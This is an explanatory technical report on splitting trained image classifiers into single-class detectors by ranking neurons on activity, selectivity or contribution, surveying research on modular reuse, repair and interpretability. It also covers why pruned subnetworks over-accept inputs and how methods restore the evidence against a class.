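# Splitting an image classifier into single-class detectors made from its most active neurons

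## What it means to split an image classifier by class

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using constants, called weights, that come from training on labelled examples. Programmers don't write separate parts for cats and trucks into such a network, and training doesn't label its parts by class. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find a part for each class that they can cut out of a trained network, run on its own and move to another network.

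### From pixels to a class score

A picture enters the network as a block of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a research collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a class score or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) denotes the C class scores for an image x by z₁(x), …, z_C(x) and the predicted label by argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x), the index of the largest score.

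Suppose the scores are 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for truck, so the answer is cat. Software often converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here that gives roughly 57%, 43% and 0.1%. The conversion never changes the order of the classes. The gap between the top two scores, here 0.3, is called the margin. When the margin is small, a slight change to the picture or the network could change the answer, in this case from cat to dog.

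In a fully connected layer, one of the network's two main kinds of layer, each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. A neuron that takes a CIFAR-10 image as direct input therefore has 3,072 weights. The neuron's result then usually goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so, as *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) points out, it might as well be absent for that image. This makes activity a plausible first guide to which neurons are needed to detect a class.

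A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter computes one weighted sum at each position. Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours and so has 75 weights. On a 32 by 32 image without padding at the edges, it fits in 28 by 28 positions, so the same 75 weights produce a grid of 784 numbers, called a channel. The weights are shared across positions because a filter that detects a horizontal edge in one corner should be just as useful in another. According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), filters in the first layer often respond to edges and opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

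Weight sharing makes convolutional layers harder to cut than fully connected ones. Deleting a neuron from a fully connected layer removes only that neuron's weights. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in its channel's output grid, so setting them to zero to switch off one position switches off all the others too. Pan and Rajan (2021) met this problem in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, when they extended their earlier method to convolutional networks. They worked around it by recording which grid positions stay at zero for a given class. Ngo and colleagues instead keep or drop whole channels, and measure how active a channel is by averaging its grid. In this report, a *unit* is either a neuron of a fully connected layer or a channel of a convolutional one. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given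 image, which for a channel is usually the average over its grid.

Convolutional networks were the leading image classifiers from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, which came from language processing, have led since then. Most work on splitting has used convolutional networks, though Lee and colleagues also tested a vision transformer.

### The idea in four steps

1. **Rank the units.** Run many images of one class, say cats, through the network, record every unit's activation, and sort the units by how active they are.
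2. **Keep the top ones.** Retain the most active units and remove the rest. The list of ones and zeros that records which units stay is a *mask*, and what remains of the network is a *subnetwork*. Ngo and colleagues, for example, keep a unit if it is active on at least 90% of the class's training images.
3. **Make the result a yes-or-no detector.** A subnetwork built only from cat-related parts has no way to reject a picture. It needs some representation of everything that is not a cat. With that added it becomes a *single-class detector*, which much of the literature calls a module.
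4. **Swap in a better one.** If the cat detector is weak, take a cat detector from another network (the *donor*) and put it in place of the weak one in the first network (the *host*).

The procedure assumes that a unit that is highly active on cat pictures helps recognize cats in particular, and that there are few enough such units to extract. Either assumption can be wrong, because a unit may respond to several unrelated things, and the information about a class may lie in a pattern across many units, most of which are also used for other classes.

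The idea comes partly from software engineering. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) borrowed the principle, familiar from the work of David Parnas and Edsger Dijkstra, that each part of a program should deal with one concern and hide it from the rest, and they treated each class as a concern. In well-organised code, a programmer can drop or fix one function by editing it, but changing one class in a neural network requires changing the training data and retraining the network.

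The idea also comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles on "circuits", groups of neurons and the connections between them. The collaborators set out to study InceptionV1, a classic vision network of around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. In the opening essay, they proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that meaningful circuits connect these features, and that the same features and circuits appear in different networks.

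These two starting points lead to different parts. The software engineer starts with the list of classes and divides the network to match it. The interpretability researcher starts with the neurons and finds, for instance, curve detectors, which the Distill group reported in every vision network it had explored in detail. A curve helps to recognise a wheel, a plate and a cat's ear, so a curve detector doesn't belong to any single class.

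### One class against the rest

Breaking a choice among many classes into yes-or-no questions is much older than splitting neural networks. In one-against-the-rest classification (also "one-vs-all"), a problem with N classes becomes N yes-or-no problems. The classifier for class i is trained with the images of class i as positive examples and all other images as negative ones. A new image is run through all N classifiers and gets the label of the class whose classifier gives the highest value. Rifkin (2006), in the MIT lecture *Multiclass Classification*, writes this rule as f(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x), where fᵢ is the i-th classifier. The main alternative trains a classifier for every pair of classes and adds up the results.

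One-vs-all classification works well despite two apparent weaknesses. With ten classes of equal size, each classifier has nine negative examples for every positive one, and a value of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that the scheme is as accurate as any other approach, provided the yes-or-no classifiers are well tuned. The figures in Rifkin's lecture mostly support this. On a data set of 26 letters, one-vs-all had an error rate of 2.75%, compared with 3.85% for the pairwise method. But on a set with 48 classes and only about eleven examples of each, one-vs-all did clearly worse, at 53.7% against 42.8%.

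That evidence supports the format, but it does not apply to detectors cut from a network. Rifkin and Klautau worked with classifiers such as support vector machines (an older, non-neural method), each trained from the start to separate one class from the others. An ordinary network is trained only to score the correct class above the others on the same picture. Adding 100 to all ten scores changes neither the answer nor the softmax probabilities, so a cat score of 4.1 on its own does not mean the picture shows a cat. Pan and Rajan encountered this problem in practice. A network stripped down to the parts for one class predicted that class whatever the input, so they put back some of the connections that matter for the other classes.

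Once there is a detector for each class, someone has to combine them again. A multi-class classifier made out of single-class detectors is a *composed classifier*, and the simplest kind runs all the detectors on the same image and lets the most confident one win. Pan and Rajan phrase their version as a vote. If exactly one detector gives a yes, its class is the answer. If several do, or none, the answer is the class whose detector gives the highest probability of yes. For detectors with just two outputs, yes and no, whose probabilities add up to 1, the vote makes no difference: a lone yes is above one half and every other detector is below it, so the lone yes is also the most confident. (Pan and Rajan write "multi-label" for this kind of problem. In the more common usage that term means that one image can carry several labels at once, which is not what they study.)

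Detectors that come from the same network can also be merged. Ngo and colleagues join them layer by layer and include each shared unit only once, so the merged network cannot be larger than the original. If the detectors are run side by side instead, their total size can exceed the original's. For example, ten detectors that are each half the size of the original add up to five times its size.

### Reuse, repair and understanding

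People split classifiers for three reasons, and a split that serves one of them can fail another.

The most developed aim is reuse. Pan and Rajan give the example of a network that recognises the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Someone who needs to read only binary numbers could extract the detectors for 0 and 1 and combine them into a two-class classifier. Normally, they would filter the training set down to those two digits and train a new network. One split would cover many such requests, since ten classes allow 1,013 different selections of two or more. The reuse succeeds if the combined classifier, without further training, is about as accurate on its classes as a network trained only on them, and preferably smaller than the original network.

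Pan and Rajan's other reuse example is harder. They built a classifier for base-12 numbers, which need A and B as extra digits, by combining detectors from the digit network with detectors from a second network that recognises the letters A to J. The detector for 8 comes from a network trained without any images of B, so it was never trained to tell the two apart. The combined classifier was about eight percentage points less accurate than a network trained directly on the twelve classes.

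The fourth step is meant to repair a faulty network. Pan and Rajan imagine one network that recognizes every digit well except 5, and a second that recognizes 5 correctly. Retraining the first network could make it worse at the other nine digits, whereas replacing only its detector for 5 would leave the other detectors unchanged. To test this, they deliberately trained a faulty network on only 500 examples of 5 and 6,000 of each other digit. After the swap, overall accuracy rose by 1.84 points.

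A repair succeeds only if it improves accuracy on the weak class without making the others worse. Measuring accuracy on 5s alone is not enough, because a 5 detector that reports high confidence for every picture gets all the 5s right. The highest-confidence rule would then also label 3s and 6s as 5s.

In their 2021 paper, Pan and Rajan apply the same thinking to a real failure. Google's photo app had tagged a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing the label "gorilla" and related ones such as "chimpanzee" and "monkey". They describe four ways in which a split network could have helped:

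- Replace the gorilla detector with one from another trained network that does not make the mistake. Such a network may not exist, because large models are expensive to train.
- Train a small network on just two classes, people and gorillas, check that it behaves properly, split it, and move its gorilla detector into the faulty network. This needs some training, but far less than starting over.
- Delete the gorilla detector. This costs nothing and, like Google's own fix, leaves the underlying misclassification unaddressed.
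- Keep the faulty network, and whenever it answers "person" or "gorilla", check the answer with detectors from a network that works. The check adds computation.

This example is only an illustration. Pan and Rajan's experiments used ResNet networks (a common convolutional design) on public research data sets. The swaps would help only if the new gorilla detector scored such photographs lower than the host's own person detector did.

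The third aim, understanding the network, sets the strictest standard, because a composed classifier can be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. Lee and colleagues start their procedure from such a case. Their detector for each class k is the entire network, from which they take the score for k and the highest score among the other classes. Choosing the class whose detector gives it the highest score reproduces the original network's answers exactly, because all ten detectors are complete copies of it. A split reveals structure only if the detectors are substantially smaller than the network and substantially different from one another.

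The usual measure of difference between two detectors is their *overlap*, the share of units or weights they have in common. Its value depends on the denominator. Suppose two detectors of 30 units each, taken from a network of 100 units, share 15 units. Lee and colleagues divide by the number of units that appear in at least one detector, which is 45 here, and would get 33%. Ngo and colleagues count weights instead of units and divide by the total number in the original network. Applying the same method to the units in this example would give 15%.

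Lee and colleagues also argue against using test accuracy to judge whether a split has preserved the network's behaviour. Most test images are easy, and two classifiers can agree on all the easy ones but draw the border between cat and dog in different places. They therefore test the 20% of images with the smallest margins. They accept a split only if the composed classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10% of these images, no two detectors overlap by more than half (by the researchers' own measure), and every detector has lost at least 30% of its units. A small language model met all of these conditions on one of two text-classification tasks. The two image classifiers they tried, a ResNet and a vision transformer, did not meet them under any setting.

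## Ranking neurons by how active they are on each class

The simplest way to choose the units for a cat detector is to rank them by how active they are on pictures of cats. This can fail badly, because a unit can be very active on cats without affecting the cat score. Researchers have proposed other scores that correct for this, but most of these need more computation.

### Activity, contrast and contribution

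Write aᵢ(x) for the activation of unit i on image x, and D_c for the set of images of class c, which has |D_c| members. The unit's *mean activation* on the class is

mᵢ(c) = (1/|D_c|) · Σ aᵢ(x), where the sum runs over all images x in D_c.

A network that tells cats, dogs and trucks apart might have four units, n1 to n4, in its last layer before the class scores. The cat score is a weighted sum of the four units' activations.

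| Unit | Mean on cats | Mean on dogs | Mean on trucks | Weight to the cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| n2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| n3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| n4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

Ranking the neurons by mean activation on cats gives the order n1, n2, n3, n4, which puts a useless unit first. n1 is nearly as active on dogs and trucks as on cats, so its output barely helps to tell them apart. Its weight is also zero, so it has no effect on the cat score. A unit like this may respond to something that almost every photograph contains, such as a strong edge.

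The 90% rule of Ngo and colleagues depends on how often a unit is active rather than how strongly. If freq(i, D_c) is the number of images in D_c on which unit i has a non-zero activation, the unit stays for class c when

freq(i, D_c) / |D_c| ≥ τ,

with a cut-off τ of 0.9. The count and the mean can disagree. A unit that outputs 1.5 on every cat and a unit that outputs 15 on one cat in ten have the same mean, but only the steady one passes. The rule does nothing about n1, though: if n1 outputs roughly 5 on every picture, it passes for all three classes. The rule works on any trained network, but Ngo and colleagues' own training method first pushes unneeded activations down to zero, which makes "non-zero" a stricter condition than it is in an ordinary network.

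A natural repair is to subtract the unit's activity on everything else. *Contrast* is the mean on the class minus the mean on the remaining images:

dᵢ(c) = mᵢ(c) − mᵢ(not c).

With equal numbers of dogs and trucks, n1 has a mean of 4.85 on the rest, so its contrast is only 0.15, while n2 gets 1.9. Dividing the contrast by the sum of the two means gives a *selectivity index*:

sᵢ(c) = (mᵢ(c) − mᵢ(not c)) / (mᵢ(c) + mᵢ(not c)).

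*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted this index from neuroscience and computed it for whichever class activates the unit most. The index is 1 for a unit active on that class alone and 0 for a unit equally active on all classes. For cats, n2 gets 0.90 and n1 gets 0.02. The division removes the unit's scale, which can mislead. A unit with a mean of 0.02 on cats and 0.001 on everything else has the same index as n2, but with the same weight it would add only a hundredth as much to the cat score.

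*Contribution* takes into account the weight wᵢ(c) from unit i to the score for class c. The unit's average contribution to that score on images of the class is wᵢ(c) · mᵢ(c). The three scores rank the four units as follows.

| Unit | Mean activation | Contrast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 5.0 (1st) | 0.15 (3rd) | 0 (3rd) |
| n2 | 2.0 (2nd) | 1.9 (1st) | 2.0 (1st) |
| n3 | 1.5 (3rd) | 1.0 (2nd) | 0.9 (2nd) |
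| n4 | 0.3 (4th) | −1.45 (4th) | −0.24 (4th) |

Contrast and contribution agree in this example, but they can disagree. Contrast ignores the weight, so a unit that is active only on cats ranks high even if its weight in the cat score is zero. Contribution ignores how active the unit is on other classes. If n1 had a weight of 1, it would contribute 5.0 and rank first, even though it would add nearly the same amount to the cat score of every dog and truck image.

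Multiplying the contrast by the weight solves both problems and changes the ranking. n2 is still first with 1.9, but n4 moves from last to second with 1.16, ahead of n3 with 0.6 and n1 with 0. n4's contrast and weight are both negative, so their product is positive. n4 is most active on trucks, where it lowers the cat score by 2.0 on average. Its activity is evidence against cats, and a cat detector that leaves it out loses most of what keeps it from mistaking trucks for cats.

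### Gradients and ablation

Only units in the last hidden layer have a weight that connects them directly to a class score. A unit in an earlier layer affects the score through all the layers after it, and its effect depends on the activations of other units. The usual substitute for the weight is the gradient ∂z_c/∂aᵢ, the rate at which the score z_c changes with the unit's activation aᵢ. The product aᵢ · ∂z_c/∂aᵢ estimates the unit's contribution on one image. In the last hidden layer, the gradient equals the weight, so the product equals the contribution in the table.

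A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that the product is prone to noise. The product can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the cat score rises by the same amount as a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. If the unit outputs 2, the gradient is zero, so the product is zero, even though the unit has raised the score by 1.

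*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the version that starts with the whole layer switched off, the formula is

IGᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(t·a)/∂aᵢ dt,

where a is the list of the layer's activations and t scales them all up from zero to their real values. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is correct. The values for all units in the layer add up to the total change in the score. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a few steps. Melander and colleagues used ten, along a path that starts from a baseline image. For 50,000 images and 16 layers of ResNet-50, this took 4.1 hours on one graphics card, against 1.3 hours for a single-gradient method. *NeurFlow* (2025) compared several such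 methods for scoring the links between neurons, and integrated gradients did best, about level with a close relative called Gradient SHAP.

Mean activation needs no gradient, only one pass of each image through the network. *Ablation damage* takes far more computation. It is the drop in accuracy on the class when a unit is switched off, so it measures the unit's effect directly instead of estimating it, but every unit requires another full run of the test images. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 channels, so ranking them takes 256 extra runs.

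Ablating a unit usually means setting its activation to zero, but one can also hold it at its average value, which Morcos and colleagues found did more harm on CIFAR-10. A fall in the class score lowers accuracy only when another class overtakes it, so ablating a unit that contributes a lot on easy images can leave accuracy unchanged. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, which makes both look dispensable.

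### Other choices that change the order

Activations can differ greatly in size between layers, so a single ranking of the whole network may consist mostly of units from the layer with the largest activations. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by rescaling each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1. Another option is to rank each layer separately and keep its top units, but the researcher then has to choose how many to keep in each layer, which a single ranking would determine.

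Class-specific units can be easier to find in an earlier layer than in the one closest to the output. *CASE* (2025), which presents a method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, compared two late layers of the DenseNet network. In the final normalisation layer, nearly all channels were active at similar levels, whatever the class. In the last convolutional layer, just before it, few channels were active, but their pattern differed clearly between classes. Ranking channels by activity is therefore much more useful for telling classes apart in the convolutional layer.

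Averaging a channel over its grid also affects the order. On an 8 by 8 grid, a channel that outputs 6.4 at one position and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.1, the same as a channel that outputs 0.1 everywhere. Taking the maximum instead would give 6.4 and 0.1, and would favour small, strong features such as an eye. Under the frequency rule, a single nonzero position is enough for a channel to count as active, because outputs after a ReLU are never negative and the average is zero only if the whole grid is zero. Melander and colleagues sum the contributions over the grid instead of averaging them. This doesn't change the order within a layer, but across layers it favours those with larger grids.

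Both the sum and the average discard location, which can hold useful information. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) turned individual channels back into pictures and ranked them by how much of each picture's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat. Shu then removed channels from the network and tested it on other Birman pictures. With 70% of the channels removed, the network's probability for "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels with the most energy on the tail were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when channels were removed at random. The ranking from a single image also worked on other pictures of the same breed, at least for this class.

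The number of images matters most near a cut-off. Suppose a unit's true firing rate on cats is 85%, so it should fail a rule that requires 90%. It would pass by chance about 40% of the time if tested on 20 images, but only about one time in a thousand on 500, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10).

Finally, the ranked list needs a cut-off, τ. Ngo and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.95. A cut-off of 0.8 gave the most accurate composed classifiers and 0.95 gave the smallest detectors, so they chose 0.9 as a compromise. The cut-off also determines how much the choice of score matters. In the example, keeping two of the four units selects n1 and n2 under mean activation but n2 and n3 under contribution, while keeping three selects n1, n2 and n3 under both. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural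 Networks?* (2026) similarly ranks a network's weights by size and by the accuracy lost on removal, then measures how much the two lists overlap at successive depths.

### Are selective units the important ones?

In 2018 two groups switched off units one at a time in image classifiers and reached conclusions that seemed to conflict. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They set each unit to zero and compared the resulting rise in test error with the unit's selectivity index. For the digits, the rank correlation between the two (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.095, or almost zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers,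 and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

Total error is the wrong measure for splitting by class, though. A unit that matters only for cats can affect at most a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 and a thousandth of those in ImageNet, so removing it will barely change the total error.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much removing a unit lowers accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 200 test images per class, 23 points is about 46 pictures, too many to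 put down to chance. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a similar case in another network, where removing a "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large even if the drops are mostly noise, so Zhou and colleagues added a control in which they removed random mixtures of units, one at a time, instead of single units. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. This is good evidence that individual units carry class-specific information. It is also consistent with the results of Morcos and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues reproduced for overall accuracy, because a unit's selectivity can be a reasonable guide to how much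 it matters for particular classes and still be a poor guide to how much it matters for the network as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes predicts which class would lose the most accuracy without that unit. They fitted a simple model on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. Its predictions were correct 38% of the time. Replacing selectivity with the correlation between the unit's activation and each class probability gave the same figure, and using a measure of how well the unit matched visual concepts such as "bed" gave 39%. These results are far better than guessing, but most of the predictions were still wrong.

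Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average across classes, removing the first five units lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. A class can therefore depend heavily on a few units in a layer of 256. But they chose those units by accuracy loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranking units by activity would have found the same ones. A score that takes less compute, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, predicted both the overall accuracy loss and the loss on the worst-hit class. But this score is the same for every class, so it can't separate cat units from truck units.

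Training also affects the result. Both groups found that batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, leaves less class information concentrated in single units. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, spread it out even more in the layer where they applied it. A ranking that works on one network may therefore pick out much less class information in another that has the same design but was trained differently.

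In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that relying on single-unit ablation could explain why studies disagreed. Ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks don't need selective units and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse. A classifier may therefore be accurate on cats without having cat units that a ranking could find.

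### A selective unit is rarely a detector

A unit can also have a high selectivity index but be poor at recognising its class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied different measures to the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. The measures included the selectivity index and precision, which is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Earlier work had described units with a precision above 0.75 as "object detectors".

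Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a selectivity index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies and a precision of 0.98, meaning that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets in many more other images. At the threshold that best balanced catching Monarchs against rejecting other images, over 99% of the images that passed were not Monarchs. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet that they would call an object detector, and the most promising units they checked in two other networks did no better.

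This is partly because only about one picture in 580 was a Monarch, so a unit that wrongly accepts even 10% of the other pictures accepts about 72,000 of them. A subnetwork also combines evidence from many units, so no single unit has to identify the class alone. Still, the results show that the selectivity index misses overlap between classes. It compares averages, and two classes can have very different average activations on a unit even when many of their individual images produce similar activations.

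Meyes and colleagues compared activity, selectivity and ablation damage. They trained the same small network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, separately on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They then mapped each network's neurons, counting every grid position as a neuron and placing neurons with similar responses close together. On the clothing network's map, the neurons most active for a picture of trousers were in different areas from those most selective for trousers, and the neurons whose removal most affected the recognition of trousers formed a third pattern. They concluded that none of these measures is enough by itself. The evidence is fairly weak, because they judged the patterns by eye and took each activity pattern from a single picture, but it agrees with the cat example, where the most active unit is far from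 the most selective.

### Activation against attribution in recent work

Melander and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of contributions and activations. They computed each channel's contributions in ResNet-50 with integrated gradients, then used an autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each ImageNet class, they took the group that tracked the class most closely and removed its top channels. They did the same with groups based on activations. With the contribution-based groups, they could remove fewer channels to stop the network recognising the target class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy, with little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise only black widows.

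Their explanation is that a highly active unit can lower a class's score. The clearest sign of this came from the deeper half of a vision transformer, ViT-B, where removing the channels most prominent in a class's activation-based group hurt other classes more than the class itself. If that holds generally, keeping the most active channels could preserve ones that lower the class's score. The transformer tests used only ten images per class. Both comparisons concern groups found by an autoencoder, so they do not show how ranking single channels by contribution would compare with ranking them by mean activation.

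Gradients without activations aren't enough either. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranks features in a vision transformer, where a feature is a pattern of activations picked out by an autoencoder. The feature that ranked second by activation combined with gradient ranked 146th by gradient alone. A class score can be very sensitive to a feature that is barely active on the images in question, and only mildly sensitive to one that is strongly active.

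All these scores rate units one at a time, so the ten highest-scoring units may not be the best set of ten. Shu tested this on the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, by keeping some of its channels and training a new final layer on them to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With 2% of the channels kept, the most active ones gave an accuracy of 80.17%. Channels chosen at random gave 80.72% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46 over 50 draws, so choosing by activity was no better than choosing at random. On blurred and otherwise corrupted images, choosing by activity was clearly worse, at 48.98% against 50.99%.

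Strong channels often duplicate one another, so a short list of them can contain little distinct information. Shu's alternative picks the channel whose activation varies most from image to image, subtracts from every other channel whatever the chosen one predicts, and repeats. This reached 82.20% accuracy, and 51.96% on the corrupted images. Clear differences between the selection methods appear only under extreme cuts. Even with a tenth of the channels left, Shu's method lost less than one point on CIFAR-100, and the other methods were close behind. The test used one list of channels for all 100 classes and a newly trained final layer, so it is indirect evidence about single-class detectors. Redundancy would affect those detectors too, since a second unit that fires on exactly the same cats as n2 would rank just as high and add nothing.

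## Turning the selected neurons into a yes-or-no detector

If a researcher keeps only the neurons most active on cat pictures, the remaining network tends to label every picture "cat". It no longer has the neurons whose activity is evidence against a cat, because a ranking based only on cat pictures doesn't show that they are needed.

### Why the subnetwork answers yes to everything

The four-unit example shows the problem. Its cat score is n2's activation, plus 0.6 times n3's, minus 0.8 times n4's, and n1 has no effect. Suppose a score above zero counts as a yes. The average scores depend on which units the researcher keeps.

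| Units kept | Cats | Dogs | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.66 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| n1, n2, n3 (the most active) | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| n2, n4 (highest contrast times weight) | 1.76 | −0.7 | −1.9 |

The three most active units do not include n4, and without it the detector classifies both the average dog and the average truck as cats. With only n2 and n4, it classifies all three classes correctly.

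Raising the cut-off helps a little. With n1, n2 and n3, a cut-off of 1.8 lies halfway between the average cat and the average dog. But the average cat is now only 2.8 from the average truck, down from 4.56, and 2.2 from the average dog, down from 2.76, so more pictures are likely to fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Choosing a cut-off also requires pictures of other classes, while ranking neurons by their activity on cats does not.

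An ordinary classifier has no cut-off and instead compares the cat score with the dog and truck scores. This comparison fails for a related reason. Some of the neurons that raise the dog score on dogs are silent on cats, so the cat detector leaves them out. Without them, little is left to raise the dog score, and even a weak cat score wins. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting the condition from a branch of a program, so that the code in the branch still works but runs every time. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure in convolutional networks, where a network cut down for one class can give that class the highest score whatever the input.

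### Putting back the evidence against a class

Pan and Rajan's 2020 method for fully connected networks first cuts the network down to one class and then repairs it. To make a cat detector, it runs 1,000 training pictures of cats through the network, one at a time, and checks each hidden neuron's value before the ReLU. If the value is zero or negative, the algorithm sets the neuron's bias and incoming weights to zero. It also zeroes the outgoing weights, unless they lead to the output layer.

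A later cat picture that activates the neuron does not restore its weights, so a neuron is kept only if it is active on every cat picture. This is the frequency rule of Ngo and colleagues with the cut-off raised from 90% to 100%. The rule could remove almost everything, so the algorithm stops removing connections once no more than a tenth of the weights into the output layer are non-zero. It also sets negative weights in the hidden layers to zero, even for neurons that are kept. Negative weights let one feature suppress another, so removing them makes it even harder for the subnetwork to reject a picture.

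The repair uses pictures of the other classes. Whenever one of them activates a hidden neuron, the algorithm restores that neuron's original incoming weights and bias. In the example, n4 averages only 0.3 on cats and is probably inactive on at least one of the 1,000 cat pictures, so the first pass would remove it, but the first truck picture would restore it. For the output layer, the algorithm restores the weights into each output to which the original network gives a probability above a threshold on that picture.

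The detector still has ten outputs. Before reducing them to two, Pan and Rajan look for neurons in the last hidden layer, such as n1, that feed the other outputs but have a weight of zero to the cat output. If there are several, the algorithm merges them into one neuron with averaged weights. It then replaces the nine outputs for the other classes with a single "not cat" output, whose weights and bias are the averages of theirs.

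*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) later adapted the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and takes other classes into account from the start. These networks often use activation functions that rarely give exactly zero, so "inactive" has no clear meaning. The adapted method therefore compares each neuron's typical activation on the class with its typical activation on other classes, much as the contrast score does.

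### One output for everything else

Each output is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights of the other nine outputs also averages their scores. For a picture of a dog, the dog score is usually high, but the other eight of these outputs have low scores that pull the average down. The accuracy of a composed classifier can hide this effect.

Suppose a ten-class network gives a dog picture a score of 8 for dog, 3 for cat and −1 for each of the other eight classes. The cat detector's "not cat" score is the average of the nine non-cat scores, (8 − 8)/9 = 0. Its cat score of 3 is higher, so it wrongly outputs yes, with a probability of about 95%. The dog detector outputs yes with a probability of over 99.9%, so a composed classifier that picks the most confident detector still labels the picture correctly.

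This holds more generally. Suppose nobody has removed any weights, and write z_k for the score of class k, N for the number of classes and S for the sum of all N scores. The gap between the two outputs of detector k is

z_k − (S − z_k)/(N − 1) = (N·z_k − S)/(N − 1).

S is the same for every detector, so the class with the highest original score also has the detector with the largest gap, and the composed classifier always agrees with the original network. But detector k answers yes whenever z_k is above the average of all the scores, so on most pictures several detectors answer yes. After the method removes weights, the formula holds only approximately. The accuracies that Pan and Rajan report are for composed classifiers, so they don't measure how often a single detector wrongly answers yes.

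Lee and colleagues avoid the dilution by using the highest rival score instead of the average. For the dog picture, the cat detector compares 3 with 8 and answers no. Before any pruning, exactly one detector answers yes to each picture, unless the top scores tie. However, a maximum, unlike an average, can't be folded into the weights of an output neuron, so the detector has to keep all the class outputs and compare them.

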